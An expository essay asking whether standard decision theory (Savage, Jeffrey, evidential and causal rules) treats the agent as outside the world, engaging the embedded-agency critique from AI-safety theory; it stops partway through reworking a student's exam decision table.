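# Does Standard Decision Theory Assume That the Agent Stands Outside the World?

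## The parts of a decision problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with what she believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything able to deliberate and act. Much of the philosophical work builds on two books, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage and *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

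Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI-safety theory, have recently objected that the standard theories separate the agent from the world, as if she acted on it from outside. They call the supposed dividing line a Cartesian boundary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast the "dualistic" agents of such theories with embedded agents, who are physical parts of the world they reason about and act in. Some philosophers accept the objection to Savage's theory but hold that Jeffrey's comes much closer to allowing for an agent inside the world. How far the objection applies depends a good deal on which part of decision theory the objector has in mind, and the parts are easy to confuse.

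### States, acts and outcomes

A decision problem is usually presented as a table. Johanna Thoma notes that such tables have been standard since Savage's book. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, gives one for Hyperion, the titan of the sun in Keats's poem, who must either fight his young rival Apollo or flee. The numbers in brackets measure how much Hyperion wants each result.

| | Apollo is stronger | Hyperion is stronger |
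|---|---|---|
| Fight | Prison in Tartarus (−100,000) | Rule over the sun (100,000) |
| Flee | Dethroned but free (500) | Dethroned but free (500) |

The rows are acts, the things an agent chooses. The columns are states, and each state describes everything relevant that the agent's choice does not settle. Hyperion's problem needs only two states, because only the rivals' relative strength matters to it. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which is what the agent ends up with in that cell. (Savage called outcomes "consequences", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.) An option is an act available to the agent in the decision at hand. Both of Hyperion's acts are options, but Savage's theory also ranks many acts that nobody could perform.

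Hyperion does not know which column he is in. He does have a credence in each, that is, a degree of belief, which decision theorists represent by a probability between 0 and 1. Herrmann gives him a credence of 0.97 that Apollo is stronger and 0.03 that he himself is. The bracketed numbers are utilities. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility in each cell of its row by the credence in that cell's column, and add up the products:

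EU(fight) = 0.97 × (−100,000) + 0.03 × 100,000 = −94,000

EU(flee) = 0.97 × 500 + 0.03 × 500 = 500

So Hyperion should flee, if the right thing to do is to maximize expected utility.

A utility number has no meaning on its own, because we choose the zero and the unit of the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the scale with three holidays, of which a traveller likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale. If we put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If we put them at 1 and 5, it gets 4, and these numbers represent her preferences equally well. We can use either set to compare the sizes of the gaps between her utilities, but not to judge whether her trip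 to Cardiff would mean more to her than yours would to you.

### The student's table

Now take a student who may study for an exam or not. She likes passing and dislikes studying. Her utilities are 9 for studying and passing, 10 for passing without study, −1 for studying and failing, and 0 for failing without study. In other words, passing is worth ten times as much to her as the effort that studying would cost. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she does not. She draws up a table in the same way as Hyperion's:

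| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better whether she is going to pass (10 against 9) or fail (0 against −1). One act dominates another when it does better in every column, so not studying dominates studying.

Expected utility, as Hyperion calculated it, does not help, because it favors not studying whatever her credence that she will pass. If that credence is *p*, studying has an expected utility of 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1, while not studying has an expected utility of 10*p*, which is always 1 higher.

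The arithmetic is correct, but the advice is terrible, because she thinks that studying would triple her chance of getting something she values ten times as much as the effort. The same problem arises outside exams. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes a man at a party who likes to drink and must drive home. His columns are "car accident" and "no accident", and drinking is better by one unit of utility in each, so he persuades himself to drink. The layout of the table doesn't explain the error, since Hyperion's table has the same layout and works well for him. Savage and Jeffrey lead to different repairs, because Savage treats acts as functions from states to outcomes and Jeffrey treats them as propositions about the world.

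### Propositions and conditional probability

It is suspicious that the student's calculation contains a single number *p* for passing, when she started with two, 0.9 and 0.3. Those two are conditional probabilities of propositions.

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain tomorrow or that the student passes. Probability theorists usually model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. In Herrmann's example of a die roll, there are six worlds, one for each face. The proposition that the die came up even is the set {2, 4, 6}, and the proposition that it came up greater than 4 is {5, 6}. Joining two propositions with "and" gives the set of worlds they share, so "even and greater than 4" is {6}. The worlds need only be possible as far as the agent can tell.

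The conditional probability of a proposition S given a proposition A is the share of A's probability that falls where S is true as well:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

With a fair die, the probability of "even" given "greater than 4" is 1/6 divided by 2/6, or 1/2. The order matters, since the probability of "greater than 4" given "even" is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

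Two features of this definition cause most of the later problems. First, conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second. Second, the definition divides by P(A). If we use the formula to define the student's 0.9, the denominator is her credence that she will study. This is an act credence, a degree of belief about her own choice, and it is not obvious that a deliberating agent has one. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that standard decision theory as economists use it assigns probabilities to states but not to acts.

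### Two rules and a puzzle

Everyone agrees that the student should study. Decision theorists disagree about why, and the disagreement has produced two rules. Evidential decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility when she weights each outcome by its probability conditional on her choosing that option. Causal decision theory is the rule that she should choose an option with the highest expected utility when she weights each outcome by how probable she thinks it is that the option would bring it about. For an option A, with a sum over the states S, Huttegger writes the two quantities in effect as follows:

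Evidential: the sum of P(S | A) × u(S and A)

Causal: the sum of P(S) × u(S and A), where the agent's choice has no causal influence on which S is true

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the standard case in which the decision rules recommend different choices. A transparent box holds $1,000, an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor whom she believes to be very reliable has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted she would take both. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

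Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.9 to the million being there conditional on taking one box, and 0.1 conditional on taking both. With utility equal to dollars, the evidential calculation gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, so an agent who follows the evidential rule takes one box. An agent who follows the causal rule reasons that the money is either in there or it isn't. If her credence that it is there is *p*, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and two boxes are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two boxes are worth 1,000 dollars more whatever *p* is, so she takes both.

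This argument has the same form as the student's, with a thousand dollars in place of one unit of effort. To explain why someone might accept it here but not there, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses in which the columns can be "independent" of the rows. Both tables have logical independence, which requires only that every cell be possible. Neither has probabilistic independence, which requires that P(S | A) equal P(S), because studying is evidence of passing and taking one box is evidence of a million. Only Newcomb's table has causal independence, since studying helps cause a pass but nothing the agent does now can change what the predictor put in the box last night. The student's table is therefore bad by anyone's standards, while Newcomb's is bad only if a good table needs probabilistic independence. The textbook notes that each camp accuses the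 other of something like the student's mistake. The dispute remains unsettled after more than fifty years.

### Frameworks, rules and procedures

"Decision theory" has so far covered at least two different things, and there is a third.

A framework is a formal way to represent an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences. It fixes what kind of object an act is and which things can have probabilities. Savage's framework and Jeffrey's are the main examples. A decision rule is a principle about which option to choose once the theorist has represented the problem in a framework. The evidential and causal rules are examples. Several rules can use the same framework. Causal decision theorists can work in Jeffrey's framework, for instance, though people often associate it with the evidential rule, which was Jeffrey's own. Huttegger even says that evidential and causal decision theorists agree about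 the agent's beliefs and disagree only about how to evaluate her acts.

A procedure is the process a mind or a machine runs to make a choice. Expected utility theory mostly does not describe such procedures. *Decision Theory*, the Encyclopedia.com entry, describes the maximization of expected utility as "a way of assessing the results of such procedures", and holds that rational people need only act as if they were maximizing. A driver who brakes out of habit may perform the act with the highest expected utility without calculating it.

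This matters because a boundary in one of these places need not be a boundary in the others. Suppose a laptop calculates expected utilities from a Savage-style table. Savage's framework sharply separates states, which have probabilities, from acts, which do not, but the laptop is still physically part of the room, drawing current from the wall and warming the air. An agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, might have a credence of 0.8 that she will take one box. Her framework doesn't separate acts from states as Savage's does, because her beliefs cover her own conduct along with everything else. If she follows the causal rule, she still holds her credences about the contents of the box fixed while she compares the two acts, so any separation lies in the rule. A programmer could also give a machine a detailed model of itself but let it send and receive signals only through one fixed port,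 in which case the separation lies in the machinery.

Admittedly, the levels are not completely separate. Someone who builds a machine by copying a framework into code may also copy the framework's line, and the machine could then have a blind spot there. But showing that this happens takes a separate argument. Finding a line in Savage's definitions does not show that there is one in every agent whose choices his theory can represent.

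A Cartesian boundary is a supposed line in a theory between the agent and the world she acts on. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different kind of substance from the body. Nobody in this dispute attributes that view to Savage, and a materialist can use a theory that has a Cartesian boundary. In engineering, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to the split between a language model and the software that carries out its commands, explicitly "not as a metaphysical claim".

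In its mildest sense, "Cartesian" describes any decision table. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world. This is a general form of a table with rows and columns. It is called Cartesian because the agent is formally separate from the environment within a given frame. But the same world allows many frames. In one, the agent is a whole corporation. In another, the agent is its sales department, and the rest of the firm belongs to the environment. The separation depends on how the theorist draws the frame, so it does not imply that the agent is outside the physical world.

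## What the charge says and where it came from

The fullest statement of the objection is *Embedded Agency*, a survey by Demski and Garrabrant. It first appeared in 2018 as a series of posts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked on the theory of AI safety. The survey is informal and contains more open problems than results. Most of its argument rests on a contrast between two characters.

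### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures. He is clever enough to hold in his head the whole of every game he might be playing, and he is only ever unsure which one it is. Once he knows that, he knows what every press would do. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

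Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her next action is a fact about that environment, just as the position of the furniture is. Her brain is a small part of the environment, so she cannot store a complete model of the whole, let alone a model of each way it might be. Her brain is also made of ordinary matter, so things around her can damage it, and she can improve or damage it herself.

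Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent, whom they call Emmy. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts are similar to the parts of everything else. They warn against treating these as four separate problems, because one tends to lead to another. For example, an environment much larger than Emmy might contain a copy of her, and it would then be unclear which events count as her output.

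Alexei has a formal counterpart in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI sends actions to an environment it is learning about and receives observations and rewards from it. A computer could run any of the environments AIXI considers, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic. They feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

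Demski and Garrabrant agree that every theory idealizes and that nobody thought of AIXI as a blueprint. They imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take forever to run, and they side with the theorist, who answers that the model is meant to explain something, not to run. They object that AIXI succeeds by updating on a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, while Emmy has problems of a different kind, which a rough version of AIXI's method would not solve. They also say they are not predicting that future machines will fail for lack of a better theory of choice. They give AI risk as one reason for the work, but they present embedded agency mainly as a gap in our understanding of what an agent is.

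### Choosing without a function

Many formal accounts of choice reduce to one instruction, arg max f(a). The function f gives each available action a score, such as its expected utility, and arg max returns the action with the highest score. Suppose Alexei is playing a game in which he can press A or B. He imagines playing it once with each option and finds that A earns 3 points and B earns 7. So f(A) = 3 and f(B) = 7, and arg max returns B.

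Now suppose Emmy faces two buttons, A and B, and has a complete and correct description of her world. Because she is part of that world, the description includes the fact that she presses B and gets 7 points. It has no entry for what happens when she presses A. To find f(A), she must consider a world that differs from the one described, and there are many she could choose. In one her finger slips, in another she has misread the labels, and in a third a fault in her brain makes her press A and then causes her further harm. These worlds may have different scores, and she can't tell from the description which of them to use for f(A).

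In Demski and Garrabrant's words, Emmy "doesn't have a function. She just has an environment". They think nobody can yet say what choice is for such an agent without "major type errors". In programming, a type error is giving an operation the wrong kind of object, such as asking for the square root of a word. The operation arg max needs a function, and the world isn't given to the agent as a function.

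Copies of the agent add another difficulty. Suppose Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2 run the same program and have the same past experiences. When Model 1 works out f(A), should she imagine only her own hand pressing A, or both robots' hands? The two may give different scores, and the right one depends on how much of the world she counts as herself.

One could object that the trouble comes from the complete description, which no real agent has, since a person who is unsure what she will do can consider both presses. Demski and Garrabrant answer that uncertainty makes the scores well defined but doesn't make them sensible. If Emmy could press A only through a fault in her brain, she will expect pressing A to bring the consequences of a faulty brain, and she may avoid A for that reason alone. They don't claim that people often get into this state. Their main example, the five-and-ten problem,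 is about a formal agent that reasons its way to taking $5 when it could have had $10. They note that humans have no trouble taking the $10, and see this as evidence that people do something when choosing that the formal theories leave out.

I think the missing function matters more than the missing computing power. A bigger brain would let Emmy store a better description, but that description would still record only one press.

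### The hole for the agent

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that textbook decision problems seem easy to set up because we look at them from outside. Someone who presents Newcomb's problem first describes the boxes and the predictor, then compares the winnings of an agent who takes one box with those of an agent who takes two. To make this comparison, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work of setting up the problem.

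Herrmann likewise filled in Hyperion's table, with a row for fighting and a row for fleeing, before anyone asked what Hyperion would do. In Emmy's position, Hyperion would have had to fill in both rows himself, knowing that one describes something that never happens. He could observe his act and its result, but not the function that links each of his possible acts to its result.

*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a short forum post, names the two positions. On the embedded view, the agent uses her decision rule both to evaluate her options and as evidence about the world, since it can help her predict what she and anyone like her will do. On the external view, a theorist uses a rule to rank agents who need not follow it. For example, an agent's program might always make her choose one box in Newcomb's problem. On the embedded view, it is odd to ask how much she would have won with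 two boxes, because she doesn't take two in any world that fits the description. On the external view, the theorist compares her with a different agent who takes two.

This distinction also gives defenders of standard theory a reply. If expected utility theory is a standard for assessing choices, as the Encyclopedia.com entry holds, then the person applying it may be a theorist outside the problem, who needs a hole for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant partly concede this, allowing that we may be "fooling ourselves" in thinking that there are correct answers about acts nobody performs. But intelligent agents do *something* in the real world to make decisions, and calling the hypotheticals subjective doesn't explain what it is. The reply is therefore good if the theory only assesses choices but poor if it is supposed to guide Emmy while she deliberates, and many decision theorists want a theory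 that does both.

### Earlier versions of the complaint

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already remarked that the usual framework in AI is "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind", because it places the agent's computation outside the environment. They worried that an agent that does not recognize that its memory or computer could be altered might take large risks with both.

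They remove the separation in two steps. First they put the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can rewrite them, while a device outside the world still runs the code. Then they have the environment run the code as well. The value of a history up to time t is then

V(π before t) = the sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π before t) × [γₜ × u(π up to t) + V(π up to t)]

Here πₜ is the agent's program and memory at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state given the earlier ones. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because the environment can write anything into the agent's memory.

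Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a small patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Other patterns drift across the grid and can destroy it. The agent may also drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring say that once the agent and environment start to interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear.

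The formula still contains an arg max, however, because the best agent is defined as the one whose initial program, up to some fixed length, has the highest V. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes which write the first program, such as human programmers, exercise "genuine choice", and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the standpoint of a designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put in it. I think the objection is fair, because although the formula no longer separates the agent from her environment, it still separates whoever chooses the agent from the world in which the choice takes effect.

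The word "Cartesian" came into this literature through a different question about learning, which was how a reasoner could come to believe that she is a physical thing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI began a series of posts on it in 2013. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger 2020), an index to the series, describes Cartesian reasoners as assuming a strict boundary between themselves and their environments. His standard example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data and favors the shorter ones. Naturalized induction is his name for the unsolved problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant credit him with the idea that such a reasoner needs a "bridging hypothesis" to connect what it knows by introspection with what it believes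 about the universe.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) extended the complaint from learning to action. He writes that in Solomonoff's model the agent is sealed off from the environment except for a small slit through which observations arrive. Hutter adds a second slit for actions. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. She can take one in the ordinary way, or she can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long computation. The box has a thermometer inside and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, which a long computation may cause. Hutter's model cannot represent this game because its environment receives only the agent's output, which is the same however much heat she gave off computing it.

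To score an agent in this game, a theorist has to ask whether the agent could have cracked the box without overheating, and the answer depends on her hardware. Soares concludes that we lack a general way to identify the actions that an embedded agent "could have taken". Hutter did not face this problem because he defines an environment as something that responds to any sequence of actions. Soares also says that Orseau and Ring's formula requires a distribution ρ that already contains our beliefs about the world, and so explains little about how an agent inside the world could form such beliefs.

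The models discussed so far come from AI. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, also considers the philosophers' evidential rule, citing Jeffrey, and raises two objections. First, a theorist who applies the rule must specify a set of actions and, for each action, the event that the agent takes it. Second, if the world is deterministic and the agent's description of it is accurate enough, every action she will not take has probability zero, so the conditional probabilities that the rule needs for those actions are undefined.

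### An exchange with two philosophers

Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, philosophers then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, later discussed decision theory in writing with Garrabrant, Demski and Bensinger. Bensinger published the conversation as the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Much of it covers other topics, but it shows that Garrabrant and Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, draw somewhat different lessons from the boundary.

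Garrabrant says the evidential rule is "obviously philosophically correct", in the way that Bayesian reasoning is. He finds the causal rule uglier and thinks it gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But he says that embeddedness means "non-ideal conditions everywhere", and he suspects that the causal rule is better suited to an agent whose beliefs are a bit strange. So he doesn't treat embeddedness as a refutation of the evidential rule. He worries about agents who fall short of the ideal but act as if they met it, which he thinks can be catastrophic.

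Demski is less willing to accept the existing ideal. He thinks a true standard of rationality should give embedded agents sound advice, and that existing standards are very far from doing so. He points to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They have provable guarantees of good reasoning, yet a large finite computer could run one. He hopes for more such "realizable ideals". He also wonders whether realistic agents have a prior, meaning a single assignment of probabilities from which all their later beliefs derive, or only a series of "semi-coherent belief states".

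The disagreement affects how to interpret the charge. On Garrabrant's view, a dualistic theory can be correct as an ideal and still be dangerous as a guide, whereas Demski's view implies that a theory that gives Emmy bad advice has also failed as an ideal.

Garrabrant also distinguishes agents who think "I am a physical object" from agents who think "I am an algorithm". An agent of the second sort decides as if she controlled every system that runs her algorithm, so Emmy Model 1 would count both robots' hands as hers. Garrabrant thinks that most decision theorists have not really considered this way of thinking about oneself. It changes where the agent draws the boundary between herself and the world, but she still needs some boundary to say what she controls. Garrabrant also hopes that successors to his Cartesian frames will make the question of evidential or causal evaluation go away.

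### Five claims

People who call decision theory Cartesian have at least five different features in mind. A theory may have some of them without the others.

1. The agent's acts lie outside what she has beliefs about. The Alignment Forum's entry on embedded agency, by Ben Pace and others, makes this claim in so many words: theories such as Bayesianism suppose a separation between the agent and the things she has beliefs about. If what Emmy does is a fact about her environment, a theory of her beliefs should be able to represent her opinion about it.

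2. Outcomes are treated as a function of the act, with the rest of the world held fixed. This is the arg max complaint. It has two parts, since one may ask whether there is such a function at all, and also whether we get it by changing the act and leaving everything else as it was.

3. The agent must not know her own choice. If she is certain that she will not press A, then the probability of anything given that she presses A is zero divided by zero. This claim is compatible with her having a good deal of information about what she will do, as long as it stops short of certainty.

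4. Her options are supplied from outside the theory. The theorist cuts the hole and lists what may go in it. Soares's question about what an agent could have done belongs here, and so does the complaint in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that someone has to specify the set of actions.

5. She meets the world only through fixed channels and can hold a full model of it. Alexei has both features, which is why they usually come up together, but a simple robot with one sensor and one motor has fixed channels and hardly any model at all.

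Orseau and Ring's agent has no fixed channels, so the first half of claim 5 is false of it. Claim 4 is still true of it, because the theorist specifies the set of initial programs that the theory compares. Claims 1 and 3 are also easy to confuse, but they apply to different kinds of theory. An agent with no beliefs about her acts cannot know her choice in advance, so a theory that fits claim 1 avoids the division by zero. The problem can arise in theories that let her have such beliefs.

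### Which theories are the target

Demski and Garrabrant say that dualistic assumptions "show up all over our current best theories of rational agency". Their evidence is narrower than this claim. Their worked example is AIXI, and most of what they say about other theories concerns Bayesian reasoning in general. They also criticize game theory on these grounds, because they think it divides the world into agents and non-agents and gives the agents special treatment.

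AIXI maximizes expected reward, much as Hyperion maximizes expected utility, but its definition has a lot of structure that Hyperion's table lacks. AIXI and its environment take turns exchanging signals through fixed channels, and AIXI starts with a probability for every computable environment. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict changes to its own code. This doesn't show that Savage's theory has the same gap, which someone would have to find in Savage's own definitions.

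Savage seems a natural target for claims 1 and 2, since his acts are functions from states to outcomes and only the states have probabilities. The claims apply less clearly to Jeffrey, who treats acts as propositions, because saying that Emmy's action is just another fact about her environment is very nearly saying that it is a proposition. But the complaints about zero probability and the list of actions are aimed at the evidential rule, and Jeffrey's framework does not obviously escape them.

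Demski wants to keep expected utility. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* he describes his position as conservative and close to Bayesian expected utility theory, and he argues only against one account of that theory, which he calls "reductive utility". He prefers the framework of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

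## Savage's acts as functions from states to outcomes

If Savage's theory contains a Cartesian boundary, it should appear in his definitions. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage uses "the world" for the object the agent is concerned about, which may be a single egg or the entire history of the universe. A state is a description of this world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A world of one egg, which is either good or rotten, has two states, and a world of a dozen eggs has 2¹², or 4,096. An event is a set of states. For example, the event that exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten contains twelve states.

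An outcome is anything that may happen to the agent. Savage remarks that one might call outcomes "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". This phrase separates what the agent cares about from what she is uncertain about. It sounds like the division that Demski and Garrabrant object to, but Savage's outcomes can include the well-being of other people and the will of God, so the phrase doesn't separate the agent's body from the rest of the world.

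In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. The cook must either use the sixth egg in the omelet or let it go to waste.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
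| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Savage reasons that if two acts had the same outcome in every state, there would be no point in counting them as two. He therefore identifies an act with its row in the table. If S is the set of states and C the set of outcomes, an act is a function f that assigns an outcome in C to each state in S. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function with

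f(good) = six-egg omelet

f(rotten) = no omelet, five good eggs destroyed

The function contains nothing about the cook's hands, so using her left or her right is the same act, provided that nothing she cares about depends on which she uses.

### From preferences to probabilities

Hyperion started with credences and utilities and worked out which act to prefer. Savage starts with preferences and works back. Loosely, an agent prefers f to g if she would decide on f when she had to choose between them and had no other acts available. His theorem concerns an agent who has preferences over all the functions from S to C and whose preferences meet seven conditions. For such an agent there is exactly one probability function P on events, and a utility function u on outcomes that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that

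she likes f at least as much as g if and only if the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) is at least as great as the sum of P(s) × u(g(s))

where both sums run over all the states s. (The conditions can only hold if there are infinitely many states, so strictly these are integrals.) In other words, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, and her choices reveal the credences and utilities with which she does it.

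The first condition is that she can rank any two acts and that her ranking is transitive, so that if she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h. The second comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He imagines a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant to the decision. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy without knowing who will win. In general, if an agent would prefer f to g on learning that an event had happened, and also on learning that it hadn't, she should prefer f to g when she doesn't know whether it happened. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision, outside logic, that people accept so readily.

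In the formal version, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever it stays dry, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes if it rains. Replacing a pleasant walk with a dull afternoon as the dry-weather outcome of both acts should not affect her preference. This version involves no claim about what she would do if she knew something.

We can derive an agent's credences from her preferences among acts. Suppose she would rather have $100 than nothing, and we offer her a choice between an act that yields $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and one that yields $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. If she prefers the first, she thinks rain more probable than heads. A further condition ensures that her preference would be the same for any other prize she prefers to nothing. Another allows us to divide the world into events as improbable as we like,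 for instance by tossing the coin many times, which lets us assign numbers to her credences. If she would rather bet on rain than on an event with a probability of 10/16, but not than on one with a probability of 11/16, then her credence in rain lies between the two, and more tosses narrow the range.

Savage derives utilities for outcomes by comparing constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, with acts that yield a better outcome in some states and a worse one in others. This method put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It requires the agent to have preferences among many acts, including ones that nobody is offering her. We can infer very little about her beliefs from her choice between the two or three options in a real decision, because many combinations of credences and utilities would lead her to the same choice.

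### Two complaints about the construction

Herrmann argues that Savage's framework violates two requirements that a theory of choice must meet to suit an agent who regards herself as part of nature. Richness requires the model to include everything the agent reasons about, including herself. Austerity requires it to include only what she thinks possible.

Savage's framework breaks richness because probabilities apply only to events, which are sets of states, while acts are functions. "I choose f" is not a set of states, so the agent has no credence in it. She has credences in outcomes only given an act, and she has no desires about states, although people have many wishes about matters they can't affect. Herrmann adds that the framework specifies what she will choose from any set of options but not how she came to believe that those were her options. That belief may matter a great deal, since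 someone who learns that she can stop the rain by snapping her fingers has learned something about physics as well as about her options.

The austerity complaint concerns what the philosopher John Broome calls the rectangular field assumption, that the agent's preferences cover every function from states to outcomes. With 10 states and 10 outcomes, each state can be assigned any of the 10 outcomes, so there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, acts. The omelet example has only two states and six outcomes, which gives 6², or 36, functions, but the cook can perform only three of them. Some of the other 33 yield a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten.

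In Herrmann's main example, the states specify whether it will rain tomorrow, and the outcomes include nuclear war and peace. One act then yields nuclear war if it rains and peace if it doesn't, and the agent must rank it against every other act. Jeffrey had objected that, to imagine such an act in effect, a person would have "so radically to revise his view of the causes of war and weather" that his judgment would be worthless. Jeffrey was discussing gambles in Frank Ramsey's earlier theory, but Herrmann points out that Savage's has the same difficulty.

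Savage's theorem uses an agent's preferences among acts to measure her credences and utilities. To place an arms embargo on a utility scale that runs from war to peace, we need her to compare the embargo with acts that yield war in some states and peace in others. If she can take these acts seriously only by changing her beliefs about what causes wars, her answer depends on the changed credences rather than the ones we set out to measure. This problem arises even if she only has to say whether she would like an act and need not believe she can perform it.

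This is a serious objection to deriving credences and utilities from preferences, but it has less force against the formula for expected utility. Hyperion's calculation used two rows. Someone who takes an agent's credences and utilities as given can apply the formula to her actual options and ignore the other 10 billion functions. But then Savage's theorem no longer supplies a reason to maximize expected utility. Having to rank impossible acts also doesn't put an agent outside the world, since an agent inside the world could still have preferences about impossible acts.

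### What the function represents

The complaint about richness is central to the charge, and defenders of Savage have a good reply to part of it. A function represents what an act would bring about in each state, not what the act is made of. An astronomer can likewise represent a planet's path as a function from times to positions without implying that the planet is outside space. Savage also allows the agent to be a family, a corporation or a nation, all of which are parts of the world they act on.

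States, moreover, may describe the agent. If the condition of her body or brain affects what her acts would achieve, then it is relevant, and a state must by definition include it. Soares's Heating Up game, in which the agent takes one prize or risks overheating to win all ten, shows how this works. Hutter's model couldn't represent the game, but Savage's framework has no output channel to get in the way, so we can put her hardware into the states:

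| | The computation would overheat her | The computation would leave her cool |
|---|---|---|
| Crack the box | 0 | 10 |
| Take one prize | 1 | 1 |

If the numbers are utilities and her credence that she would overheat is 0.8, cracking the box has expected utility 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1 for taking a single prize, so she should crack the box. In the table she is a machine that gives off heat, and treating acts as functions from states to outcomes allows this.

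The reply fails once the states are detailed enough to settle what she will choose. Suppose we add a column for a state in which her circuits are arranged so that she will take the single prize. The row for cracking the box needs an entry in this column too, because a function from states to outcomes must assign an outcome to every state. The entry would be what she wins by cracking the box in a state in which she doesn't crack it. If we left the cell blank, the row would no longer be one of Savage's acts. We could fill it by imagining her circuits arranged a little differently, but we would then be describing a different state.

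The states can therefore include her temperature, her memories and even her strong tendency to play safe, but nothing that settles which option she takes now. This separates her present choice from everything else, including most facts about her. It is a much narrower division than the one between mind and matter, or between an agent and her environment.

### Repairing the student's table

In the student's table, not studying was better whether she passed or failed. Her argument misuses the sure-thing principle. Like the businessman, she finds that she would make the same choice whichever of two things she learned, and concludes that she should make it now. But her studying strongly affects whether she passes, whereas his purchase doesn't affect the election. If "she passes" were an event in Savage's sense, the principle would apply and she would be right not to study.

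The repair is to choose different states. In Savage's omelet example, the cook may not be sure whether one rotten egg will spoil the other five. She then doesn't know what her acts would lead to, even when she knows the condition of the egg. Savage replies that we should count four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition (good or rotten) and the answer to whether a rotten egg would spoil the others (yes or no). He thinks it obvious that this works quite generally, though he admits that a thorough analysis "might not be trivial".

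For the student, the states should say how passing depends on studying. Her chances of passing were 0.9 if she studied and 0.3 if she didn't. Suppose she thinks that this difference is entirely due to what studying would do for her, and that studying could never make her fail. Then she should have a credence of 0.3 that she will pass either way, 0.6 that she will pass only if she studies, and 0.1 that she will fail either way:

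| | Pass either way (0.3) | Pass only if she studies (0.6) | Fail either way (0.1) |
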